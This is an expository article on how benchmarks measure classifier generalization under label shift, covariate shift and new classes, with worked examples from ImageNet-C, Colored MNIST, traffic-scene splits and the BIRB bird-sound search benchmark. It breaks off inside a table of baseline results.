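# Benchmarks for generalization when class balance, sensor and setting change together

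## What can change between training and use?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. Developers usually test it on examples set aside from its training collection, but users run it on data from elsewhere. A difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift, and performing well despite one is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. Researchers compare classifiers on this ability using benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed task and scoring method. Many benchmarks change only one property of the data, although several often change at once in use.

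Suppose an ecologist runs a classifier trained on bird recordings from around the world on audio from an unattended recorder in a Peruvian forest. *BIRB* (Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for situations like this. Its training data come from Xeno-Canto, a public archive where volunteers have posted more than 750,000 recordings of over 10,000 species. A typical training clip is a focal recording, made by pointing a directional microphone at one bird. The forest recorder captures a soundscape instead. Its microphone picks up sound from all sides, so the bird of interest may be faint among wind, insects and the overlapping calls of other birds.

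The mix of birds differs too. Experts who annotated soundscapes from Peru found 132 species, while a set from the high Sierra Nevada in the United States has 19. How often a species calls in the forest need not match how often volunteers uploaded recordings of it, and some species in the forest may have no labelled recordings in the training data.

### Two ways to split one distribution

Call the input x (say, five seconds of audio) and the class y (the species, assuming for now one per clip). The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of a sound with a species. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

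p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each sound is, regardless of what made it, and p(y|x) is the probability of each species given a sound, which is what a classifier estimates. The prior, p(y), is how common each species is, and p(x|y) describes how one species sounds in the recordings. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that p(y) p(x|y) is the convenient form when the class causes the input. It is the natural form here because the birds produce the sounds.

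Here p is the distribution of the training data and q is the distribution of the data in use. Kinds of shift differ in which parts of the distribution stay the same between p and q.

In strict covariate shift, q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). The forest recordings may contain more rain than the archive recordings, but any given sound still indicates the same species with the same probability. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls this rather benign in principle, since the ideal classifier is the same in both places. The shift can still hurt performance in practice if the model fits badly in a region of x that had few training examples but is common in use.

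In strict label shift, q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak. More patients have the disease, but it presents in the same way as before. Others call this prior probability shift, target shift or prevalence shift.

The link from inputs to classes can also change, so that q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). Many authors call this concept shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied tables of census and traffic data. Of 169 pairs of training and test populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, they attributed most of the fall to concept shift in at least 80%. They suspect that missing variables are the cause. One income classifier trained on Californians was 81.7% accurate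 in California but 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, and adding a single census variable, on the ability to speak English, shrank the drop to 2.1 points. So whether p(y|x) changes depends partly on what x contains. Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in images and text, where people assign the label by looking at the input. The same should hold for soundscapes that experts annotate by ear, though only partly, because an expert also knows which birds live in the region.

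Finally, a class can be new: p(y) = 0 among the labelled training examples, and q(y) > 0 in use.

### Why the strict definitions rarely hold together

Bayes' rule says that p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x). Take two species, A and B, and divide the equation for A by the equation for B:

p(A|x) / p(B|x) = [p(x|A) / p(x|B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

Under strict label shift the first bracket stays fixed, so any change in the second changes the left side. If a clip fits both species equally well, the odds that it is A are even where the two are equally common, and nine to one where A is nine times as common. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence during an epidemic. In both examples p(y|x) changes, although González and colleagues remark that it seems sensible at first to assume it stays fixed, since what it means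 to belong to a class has not changed.

The exception is when no input could come from both classes. The first bracket is then always zero or infinite, so the priors make no difference, and strict label shift and strict covariate shift can both hold. González and colleagues construct such a case from two classes whose values lie in separate intervals, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as the degenerate case of a deterministic label. Birdsong fits this case poorly because distance and noise make species harder to tell apart, and some birds, such as the brown thrasher with its more than 1,000 song types, imitate other species.

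### What papers mean when they report both

Authors nevertheless often report label shift and covariate shift in the same dataset, which they can do because they use the terms more loosely. Hamer and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in the balance of labels and "covariate shift" for a wide range of differences in the data, including a new sensor or new surroundings. In the notation above, p(y) and p(x|y) both change.

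A new sensor can change p(y|x) even when the class proportions stay the same. González and colleagues treat a damaged sensor as covariate shift in which neither changes. But suppose two warblers, A and B, sing the same low phrase, and B nearly always adds a high note while A never does. In focal recordings, a clip with the phrase and no high note almost certainly comes from A. A cheap recorder that loses high notes turns many of B's songs into such clips, so the probability that one comes from A falls, even if A and B are as common as before. This is not covariate shift in the strict sense, though a benchmark paper would readily use the term.

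Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, call the combination relaxed label shift. The class proportions p(y) may change by any amount, while p(x|y) may change only within a limit:

max over y of D( p(x|y), q(x|y) ) ≤ ε

where D is some measure of distance between distributions and ε is small. They argue that even the textbook case of label shift, a change in how common a disease is, tends to be relaxed in reality. As the share of positive COVID-19 cases changed, so did treatment protocols, the age of the infected and the virus itself. The limit is harder to defend. Garg and colleagues concede that one can hardly verify a small ε from a finite sample, and they leave the formal study of it to later work. Hamer and colleagues describe the move from focal recordings to soundscapes as extreme covariate shift, so for birds "small" looks doubtful. Relaxed label shift is best read as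 a description of what happens, with less mathematical force than the strict version.

Without labels from the new place, the kinds of shift are also hard to tell apart. If the forest audio has more high trills than the archive, the forest may have more of a trilling species, or its recorder may pick up high sounds better. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states formally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish strict label shift from strict covariate shift. Some theorists respond with models that include both as special cases. In factorizable joint shift, the ratio q(x, y) / p(x, y) equals g(x) b(y) for some pair of functions. If g is constant, the result is label shift, and if b is constant, it is covariate shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) instead allows p(y|z) to change for some chosen features z, such as the month,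 while the remaining features keep their distribution given y and z. These models still restrict how the data can change, and a recorder that muffles one species but not another need not satisfy any of those restrictions.

### Correcting a prediction for new class proportions

When strict label shift does hold, the repair is cheap and needs no retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it by writing Bayes' rule once for the training data and once for the new data. Because p(x|y) = q(x|y), the two expressions for it are equal, which gives

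q(y|x) = [p(x) / q(x)] × [q(y) / p(y)] × p(y|x)

The first factor is the same for every class, so one can drop it and rescale the results to sum to one:

q(y|x) = [q(y) / p(y)] p(y|x) / Σₖ [q(k) / p(k)] p(k|x)

where k runs over all the classes. In words: multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescale.

If a species makes up 10% of the training data and 1% of the data in use, the ratio of frequency in use to frequency in training is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for "present" and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for "absent". For a clip to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.5, the corrected probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.55), or about 0.083. A prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.45, and one of 0.99 becomes 0.90.

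In an example with 10,000 clips in each setting, counting the clips that score 0.5 shows where the number comes from and what goes wrong later. The percentages are invented.

| Setting | Clips with the species that score 0.5 | Clips without it that score 0.5 | True share with the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 0.50 |
| In use, same microphone | 9 of 100 (9%) | 99 of 9,900 (1%) | 0.083 |
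| In use, new recorder | 3 of 100 (3%) | 297 of 9,900 (3%) | 0.01 |

With the same microphone, a score of 0.5 is still nine times as likely when the bird is present as when it is absent. Only the share of clips containing the bird has changed, so the formula gives the right answer. With the new recorder, distance keeps most of the real calls from reaching that score, and wind pushes more of the empty clips up to it. A score of 0.5 is now no more likely when the bird is present than when it is absent. The formula uses only the old score and the two sets of priors, so it can't correct for this and still returns 0.083, which is about eight times too high.

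The correction also doesn't account for one kind of change in bird data. Several birds can call in one clip, so these classifiers usually give each species its own yes-or-no score. The "no" group is then a mixture of all other species and background noise. When the classifier moves from worldwide data to one forest, that mixture changes, so the sounds in the "no" group change even if each species sounds the same as before.

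The new priors are often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled data by correcting the predictions with the current estimate, averaging the corrected predictions to get a better estimate, and repeating until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a network trained on two equally common classes. When the true share of one class in the test data was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Knowing the true share would have given 94.0%.

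The loop depends on the quality of the original probabilities, but it can tolerate some error in them. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports a simulation with deliberately distorted predictions. The estimated priors got worse as the distortion grew, but stayed far closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones. A new microphone can cause a worse problem by changing which clips score high and which score low. For a yes-or-no question, the correction can't fix this because it never changes the order of the scores.

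Tasche derives a test from this fact. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, and under strict label shift it is the same in both places. A clearly different ROC-AUC on labelled clips from the forest therefore rules out strict label shift. An unchanged value does not confirm strict label shift, because other shifts can also leave ROC-AUC unchanged.

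Some field evidence suggests that knowing which birds to expect is not enough to make a classifier's probabilities accurate. In *Beyond Discrimination*, Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2026) combined the scores of Perch 2.0, a bird-sound classifier, with estimates of how likely each species is at a given place and week. They measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Raw scores had a gap of 0.550 on recordings from eastern Australia and 0.614 on recordings from the northeastern United States, and adding location to the raw scores brought the gap no lower than 0.453. Adjusting the scores with a separate, worldwide set of annotated recordings, without any location data, reduced the gaps to 0.315 and 0.216. The training method of Perch 2.0 also makes its raw scores poor probabilities, so the gaps are not due only to the microphone.

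Labels from the new site help much more. When Sajja and colleagues fitted the adjustment to the target recordings' own labels, the gap fell to 0.012 and 0.019, though this is a best case because they fitted and measured on the same data. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) also found, using four models and several soundscape collections, that ten minutes of labelled audio from the target site could improve the probabilities significantly. Differences between sites made a single adjustment for all of them less effective.

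### Imbalance, rarity and new classes

Class imbalance, which is easy to confuse with label shift, means that some classes have far more examples than others within one dataset. Label shift is a difference in class proportions between two datasets. If sparrows make up 90% of both the training clips and the forest clips, there is heavy imbalance but no label shift. Label shift can also occur when the training classes are balanced. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train vision systems on balanced classes, although the classes in real tasks are rarely balanced. Schwinger and colleagues list an imbalance index for each of their soundscape collections, and the values for New York State (0.77) and Peru (0.78) are almost equal, although the birds are largely different. Training a model on one of these collections and using it on the other would involve a large label shift,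 which the index does not measure.

Imbalance and label shift also cause different problems. Imbalance leaves a model with too few examples to learn its rare classes well, even if the data in use have the same class proportions. Label shift makes the predicted probabilities wrong, even if the training data had plenty of examples of every class.

A rare class still has labelled training examples, unlike a class missing from training. Hamer and colleagues cut some species down to ten training recordings each and removed others entirely. For a species with ten recordings, the ratio q(y)/p(y) used in the prior correction may be large, but it is defined. Estimating it is harder, since the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove for their own estimator grows with these ratios. For a removed species, p(y) is zero and the ratio is undefined, so Lipton and colleagues require every class that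 occurs in use to occur in training. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* notes that even if a classifier has an output for a class, a predicted probability of zero stays at zero, because the correction only rescales. Garg and colleagues mention extensions of label shift that allow unseen classes, provided p(x|y) stays fixed for the seen ones. Telling one new species from another takes information from outside the training labels, such as a handful of labelled examples, called exemplars. Learning from so few examples is called few-shot learning.

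A "new" species that was removed from the training labels can still be audible in the background of training clips, because volunteers label the bird they meant to record and may not list the others. The model may even have learned to treat that species' song as background.

Changes of place and device are also hard to classify. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) treat data as a mixture of domains, which are groups with a common origin, such as one camera or one hospital. They call the problem domain generalization if the test domains are absent from training, and subpopulation shift if the domains are the same and only their proportions change. Neither term specifies which of p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) has changed, and a new camera, with its own view and its own animals, may well change all three. Koh and colleagues add that some problems fit neither term cleanly, for example when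 a test domain is present but very rare in the training data.

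## What does a benchmark with one controlled shift measure?

If a camera-trap classifier does worse at a new site, the cause could be the different view, the different mix of animals or both. To remove that ambiguity, the designer of a single-factor benchmark changes one property of the data and holds the rest fixed, so any change in the score should come from that property.

### Corrupting the same photographs

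*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test called ImageNet-C. It uses software to apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as camera noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Each kind has five severities, so each photograph has 75 altered versions.

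Each altered photograph keeps its objects, framing and label, so the class proportions stay the same. In the notation of the previous section, p(x|y) changes and p(y) does not. If a model recognizes a clean photograph but not its foggy copy, the fog caused the error. The control is slightly imperfect because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the files as JPEGs, so a noisy image is also lightly compressed.

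Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an early neural network. If E(f, c, s) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, then

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the later network ResNet-50 did better, at 76.7. But ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error first, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks were better at recognizing objects in general, but corruption raised their error rates about as much as AlexNet's.

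A wrong answer is also informative only if the object is still visible. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of images, leaves out the highest corruption severity because it often hides the object.

### Adding a clue that later misleads

Colored MNIST tests whether a model relies on a feature whose link to the label will not last. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) builds it from MNIST, a set of grayscale handwritten digits, in three steps:

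1. Digits 0 to 4 get label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels flip, so the shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time.
3. Images with label 1 become red and those with label 0 become green, except that some get the opposite colour. The chance of this is 20% in one training group, 10% in another and 90% in the test group.

A rule that used only colour would be right for 80% and 90% of the images in the two training groups but only 10% of the test images. A rule that used only shape would be right for 75% of the images in both training groups and the test set. Standard training produced a model with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for finding a predictor that stays valid across the training groups, reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A model given only grayscale images reached 73.5% and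 73.0%.

The digit shapes and the share of each label are the same in all three groups, so the drop to 17.1% comes from the model's use of colour.

Even so, the same visible change can alter different parts of the distribution in different benchmarks. In the original Colored MNIST, p(y|x) changes, because red usually indicates label 1 in training and label 0 at test. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version that keeps p(y|x) fixed by pairing digits with colours and selecting the pairs at a rate that depends on whether colour and label agree. Images with label 1 have one particular colour 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three groups, much as in the original, but because p(y|x) is fixed, this is covariate shift in the strict sense.

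The result can also depend on which feature is reliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swaps the roles of colour and digit, so that colour stays reliable and the meaning of the digit changes. The problem has the same abstract structure, but the practical version of IRM failed more visibly on it. A good score on the original test is therefore weak evidence that a method can find reliable features in general.

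### Resampling the classes

To simulate label shift, the designer changes how many examples of each class go into the test set and leaves the inputs unchanged. In one procedure, Lipton and colleagues give a single class a chosen share and split the rest evenly among the others. In another, they draw all the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one.

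Garg and colleagues centre the random proportions on the original ones. If p₀(y) is the original share of class y in the test data, its Dirichlet parameter is α p₀(y), and the new share q(y) has

mean p₀(y) and variance p₀(y) (1 − p₀(y)) / (α + 1)

A smaller α therefore makes a larger shift more likely. Suppose a test collection is 50% sparrows, 30% warblers and 20% owls. The draws in the table are invented but typical.

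| α | Parameters | Standard deviation of the sparrow share | A possible draw (sparrows, warblers, owls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.15 | 58%, 25%, 17% |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.35 | 12%, 81%, 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.41 | 97%, 3%, 0% |

The designer turns the last draw into a test set of 1,000 clips by picking 970 sparrow clips and 30 warbler clips at random. The clips of each species still come from the same pool, so p(x|y) stays fixed and strict label shift holds by construction. Any change in accuracy comes from the proportions. The designer also knows the true proportions, so they can check exactly how well a method estimates them.

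Values of α are not directly comparable across papers. Lipton and colleagues start from equal classes, and their α, read in the usual way, applies to each class separately. With ten classes and α = 1, their parameters add up to 10, while those of Garg and colleagues add up to 1. The same α therefore produces a much milder shift in Lipton and colleagues' setup.

It also matters whether the designer resamples the training data or the test data. Garg and colleagues change only the test data, because developers can often curate their training data but have little control over the data the model receives later. A third procedure from Lipton and colleagues removes examples of one class from the training data. This leaves fewer examples to train on and changes class imbalance together with label shift.

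### Splitting real data along one axis

A controlled shift can be built from real data. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) re-splits about 45,000 traffic scenes from a dataset released by Waymo, the driverless-car company. The task is to predict where road users will move next. One function describes each scene along a chosen axis, and a second function holds out the extreme scenes for testing. All scenes have the same format and quality, so a new sensor cannot explain a drop in performance.

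Navarro and colleagues built three versions. The first holds out the 15% of scenes that score highest for relevance to the car's safety. The second groups road layouts by structure and holds out the most distinct groups. The third holds out the 15% of scenes with the most road users that do not affect the car's behaviour. For comparison, they also split the scenes at random.

The main error measure is the distance between the true end point and the end point of the best of six predictions, plus a penalty if the model had little confidence in that prediction. With the random split, the average error of five models was 0.4% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes. It was 9.3% higher with the safety split, 11.3% higher with the road split and 19.6% higher with the split by irrelevant road users.

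Navarro and colleagues overstate their control when they write that only the shift varies. In the version with irrelevant road users, they also delete those road users from the test scenes but not from the training scenes, so the 19.6% reflects both the choice of scenes and the editing. In the safety version, the held-out scenes may be harder for any model, even one trained on similar scenes. The random split cannot rule this out because its test scenes are different. A better control would be a model trained on high-risk scenes and tested on the same held-out scenes. In the road version, the held-out layouts are simpler, mostly straight corridors, and the most basic model, which ignores the map and all other road users, had a 4.2% lower error on them.

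The held-out scenes do at least differ between the three versions. Any two of the held-out sets overlap by 1% to 9%, and two random sets of the same size would overlap by about 8%.

The percentage increases in error are also a poor guide to which model to use. With the safety split, error rose by 2.9% for the most basic model and by 9.8% for Wayformer, the most accurate model. Wayformer's error on the held-out scenes was still about a quarter of the basic model's.

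### Why designers want control

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) accept that natural variation would be preferable in principle, but they argue for artificial data because the sources of natural variation are usually unknown or impossible to control. They use software to redraw photographs in 20 visual styles. Each dataset has 20 classes, which gives 400 combinations of class and style, and a researcher can decide how strongly class and style are correlated. For example, a researcher could give wild animals warm colours and domestic animals cold ones in training, then break the link at test. An archive of ordinary photographs limits a researcher to the combinations that photographers happened to record.

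Controlling the shift also makes it easier to repeat a comparison many times. Mussard and colleagues compared methods for adapting a model to new data in 25 scenarios per dataset. The standard errors were on average 73% smaller than with existing datasets when the training and test data had the same classes, and 28% smaller when the classes could differ. Smaller standard errors matter because the differences between methods are often small.

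A third advantage is graded severity, which lets researchers see where a model begins to fail. A natural dataset rarely contains the same scene at five levels of noise. *SwordBench* reports that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, performs noticeably worse from severity 3 of ImageNet-C under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor.

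### When the test condition is no longer new

ImageNet-C measures robustness to unfamiliar corruptions only if the model has not trained on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed any additional training sets but discouraged training on the test corruptions. This guidance is hard to follow when models learn from images collected across the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images in LAION-400M, a large web collection, that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. The blur is still the cause if a model fails on a blurred copy, but a model that succeeds may have seen many blurred photographs in training.

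The remaining difficulty depends on the model and the version of the test. Li and colleagues evaluated 58 vision models and found that scores had levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model averages 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and 26.3% with the paper's method. Part of the gap probably comes from the number of classes, since 16 broad classes are much easier to tell apart than 1,000 specific ones.

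*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still uses ImageNet-C, together with two successors that add 10 and 12 further corruptions. Common image edits also still affect large models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues studied six large models from OpenAI and Meta. Nine kinds of common edit, including compression and changes in brightness, altered the models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent images) enough for the researchers to call the models generally non-robust.

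Li and colleagues responded with six distortions that are too strange to be common on the web. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. A large model that scored 99.8% on clean images scored between 24.6% and 88.2% on the six distortions. After training on the distortions, it scored between 67.4% and 97.8%, so the images still contained enough information to identify the objects. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people in a laboratory test. These distortions restore the novelty, but they are even less like anything a user would photograph.

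Colored MNIST never left much room for improvement, because its flipped labels limit a model that uses only shape to 75% accuracy, and IRM had already reached 66.9% in 2019. Simulated label shift stays useful longer because it is a procedure that designers can apply to any new labelled dataset.

### What a clean test can hide

Hamer and colleagues object that artificial datasets encourage methods that each handle one aspect of generalization and may not work together. Steady improvement on such datasets could then give a false sense of overall progress.

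This can happen when a method depends on something the designer held fixed. *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that another family of methods could in principle solve Colored MNIST equally well, by making a model's outputs for each label follow the same distribution in every group. These methods can succeed because the digit shapes and the share of each label never change. They would fail if the mix of digits changed too, but Colored MNIST alone would not reveal that weakness. Similarly, the correction for new class proportions works as intended on a resampled test set but can fail when the recorder changes too.

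The amount of shift may not match any real use either. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Their benchmark score, however, gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although fog may affect a roadside camera every winter and frosted glass may never affect it. Random class proportions also do not describe any particular forest or hospital. A designer could use the real frequencies instead, but they are often unknown for a new site.

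Koh and colleagues call tests of isolated shifts useful and important because such tests allow clean analysis, and they cite evidence that training with artificial blur helps on naturally blurry photographs. But they warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another, and they offer WILDS, their collection of naturally occurring shifts, as a complement.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting how well a model will do on new, unlabeled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most of the methods worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had shown little sign of this problem because they relied mostly on synthetic corruptions.

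## How does a bird-sound benchmark combine the shifts in one task?

An ecologist searching forest audio for a little-known bird faces a new recorder, a new mix of species and a shortage of examples at the same time. Earlier tests of few-shot learning omitted some of these conditions. The first ones divided the classes of one dataset into training and test groups, so the new classes came from the same kind of data as the old ones. Later tests took new classes from other datasets, but Hamer and colleagues object that these still ignored class imbalance and assumed that a new class never appears in the training data, even unlabelled.

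Hamer and colleagues started BIRB from recordings that volunteers and ecologists had already made. BirdCLEF, a bird identification competition, already had entrants train models on Xeno-Canto and tested those models on soundscapes. All six of BIRB's test regions first appeared in that competition. Hamer and colleagues added a common search task for every region and control over which species a model can learn from.

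### Cutting the archive into training clips

Xeno-Canto recordings last from a few seconds to more than an hour. Each has a label for the main species, with no indication of when it sings, and the pauses between songs can be long. A clip chosen at random might contain no bird at all. Hamer and colleagues therefore run a peak-finding algorithm on every recording:

1. Turn the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each band of pitch has at each moment.
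2. Estimate the background level in each band. To do this, compute the mean and standard deviation over time, drop values more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and compute both again from the rest.
3. Keep only the energy that is more than 0.75 standard deviations above the new mean, and add it up across the bands.
4. Look for peaks lasting 0.5 to 2 seconds, and discard those that are weak compared with the recording as a whole.
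5. Cut out a six-second window for each of the five strongest peaks.

The limit of five keeps an hour-long recording from contributing hundreds of clips and changing the balance between species. During training, the model receives a random five-second part of each window.

The algorithm detects loud sounds without identifying which bird made them. If a jay calls next to the microphone while a volunteer is recording a distant thrush, the window may contain only the jay but have the thrush's label. *BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark built from many of the same recordings, notes this ambiguity in peak detection.

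The archive also has a different balance of species than nature does. *Birds, bats and beyond* (Van Merriënboer, Hamer and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between how often a species appears in Xeno-Canto and its estimated population. Rare species tend to be over-represented. The San Andres vireo, a threatened bird that lives on one Colombian island, has many recordings because two contributors recorded it extensively, while the very common grey-backed tern hardly appears. This skew creates label shift without any resampling by the designer.

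### Which decision produces which difficulty

Experts marked the time, pitch range and species of every bird vocalization in the soundscapes. Hamer and colleagues kept the Pennsylvania recordings for choosing model settings and tested on the other six regions.

| Soundscapes | Species | Labels | Training recordings of these species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 48 | 16,052 | Region used only for choosing settings |
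| New York State | 96 | 50,760 | Ten per species |
| Island of Hawai'i | 27 | 59,583 | None with a label |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 89 | 6,952 | None with a label |
| High Sierra Nevada | 19 | 10,296 | Some for every species |
| Sierra Nevada | 56 | 20,147 | Some for most species, none for others |
| Peru | 132 | 14,798 | Some for certain species, none for others |

Testing on soundscapes produces the covariate shift, in the loose sense of a new sensor and setting. The size of this shift varies between regions. The Hawaiian recordings have about one labelled call every three seconds, while the Peruvian ones, which come from the hour around dawn, have about one every five seconds. The New York State recordings have about one every 20 seconds. Calls therefore overlap much more in some regions than in others.

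Searching one region at a time produces the label shift, since each region has only a small fraction of the archive's species. BIRB ranks clips for one species at a time, so there are no predicted class probabilities to correct for the new proportions. The shift still matters because the model has to distinguish each bird from the species singing around it. The number of training examples it had for that bird also depends on what Xeno-Canto's volunteers tend to record.

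To create rare classes, Hamer and colleagues randomly chose ten focal recordings of each New York species for training, which yield at most 50 windows. They kept other focal recordings of these species for testing. To create new classes, they removed from training every recording that lists a Hawaiian, Colombian or Costa Rican test species, either as the main bird or in the background. They did this wherever the recording was made, so a bird that lives in both Colombia and Peru is also new to the model in the Peruvian recordings. This is why some regions in the table mix familiar and new species.

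Thinning out and removing species are artificial interventions, much like the resampling in single-factor benchmarks. They were necessary because Xeno-Canto has recordings of the species in the test regions, so none of those species would otherwise be new. This makes the test a little contrived, since someone with focal recordings of a Hawaiian bird could include them in training. The test is closer to what someone faces when they download a trained model and want to find a sound it never learned, such as the call of a juvenile.

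### One search from start to finish

Suppose the ecologist wants to find every call of a Hawaiian honeycreeper that Hamer and colleagues removed from the training data.

The first step is to train a network to name the species in Xeno-Canto clips. This network has no output for the honeycreeper, so the search uses the network's embedding f(x) of each clip x, taken from just before the final classification step. After training, the network is frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change.

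Next, the ecologist supplies k exemplars of the honeycreeper, where k is 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. In BIRB these are focal recordings from Xeno-Canto, cut by the same peak-finding algorithm and trimmed to the middle five seconds. The average of their embeddings is the query:

c = (1/k) Σᵢ f(eᵢ)

where e₁ to eₖ are the exemplars. The Hawaiian soundscapes last about 51 hours. Five-second windows that start every 2.5 seconds give about 73,000 candidates. Each candidate w receives a score, its cosine similarity to the query:

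s(w) = c · f(w) / (‖c‖ ‖f(w)‖)

The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Sorting the candidates by score gives the ranked list that the ecologist would work through.

An invented example shows how a search can go wrong. It uses embeddings of only two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or more. Two exemplars have the embeddings (1.0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6), so the query is their average, (0.8, 0.4).

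| Candidate window | Embedding | Similarity to query | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycreeper, close by | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Another species, close by | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.84 | 2 |
| Honeycreeper, faint in wind | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.71 | 3 |
| Wind only | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.55 | 4 |

Wind has moved the embedding of the faint call away from the query, and a clear call from the wrong species ranks above it. If we pair each window that contains the honeycreeper with each one that does not, the honeycreeper window ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

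Hamer and colleagues repeat the search with five random sets of exemplars. They average the scores for each species, then average across species. They chose ROC-AUC partly because it allows comparisons between species with different numbers of calls.

The change of recorder affects the search in two places, because the network learned its embedding from focal recordings and the exemplars are focal recordings too. Even a network with a very general embedding would have to match a close, fairly clean song to faint calls among other noises.

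### Why search and not classification?

The task reflects how ecologists use these models. Monitoring projects collect thousands or even millions of hours of audio, and much of the work is finding the few relevant moments. Ecologists also need to distinguish more than species. For example, they may want to know how many young each adult has, which they could estimate by searching separately for juvenile and adult calls. A classifier with a fixed list of species has no output for "juvenile", but a handful of examples can define any sound as a class.

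The benchmark can treat common, rare and new species the same way because each one is a query. An ordinary classifier would need a special procedure for the Hawaiian birds. The search only needs embeddings, so researchers can also test a model that someone else trained for another purpose.

Freezing the network reduces the computation each search needs, because the ecologist computes the embedding of each window once and can reuse it for every later query. If the network changed for each species, the ecologist would have to run all the audio through it again.

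But freezing the network also rules out some promising methods, as Hamer and colleagues acknowledge. A frozen network can't learn from the exemplars or adjust to the sound of the new forest. Training a small classifier on top of a frozen embedding would be a compromise. Van Merriënboer and colleagues describe work where this gave good results with as few as four examples per class, even for other animals such as bats and frogs. The baseline instead only averages the exemplars. Hamer and colleagues deliberately chose this to leave room for improvement.

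The baseline ignores location, season and time of day, although BIRB allows researchers to add them. Scoring each five-second window separately is a more basic restriction, because the model can't use clues from elsewhere in the recording. A person listening to a long recording can use a clear song to identify a muffled one a minute later, or infer from one species that another is likely to be nearby.

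### What the 2023 baselines achieved

Hamer and colleagues trained on the Xeno-Canto data small and large versions of two networks, EfficientNet from image recognition and Conformer from speech recognition. They also tested two networks trained on AudioSet, a large collection of general sounds from YouTube. AudioMAE learned by filling in hidden parts of spectrograms, and YAMNet is a sound classifier. The simplest comparison used averaged spectrograms, with no learning.

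The table gives the ROC-AUC with 16 exemplars. For each region, the first number is for searching focal recordings and the second is for searching soundscapes. A random ranking would score 0.50.

| Model | New York State (rare species) | Colombia and Costa Rica (new species) | Hawai'i (new species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged spectrograms | 0.62 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.47 |
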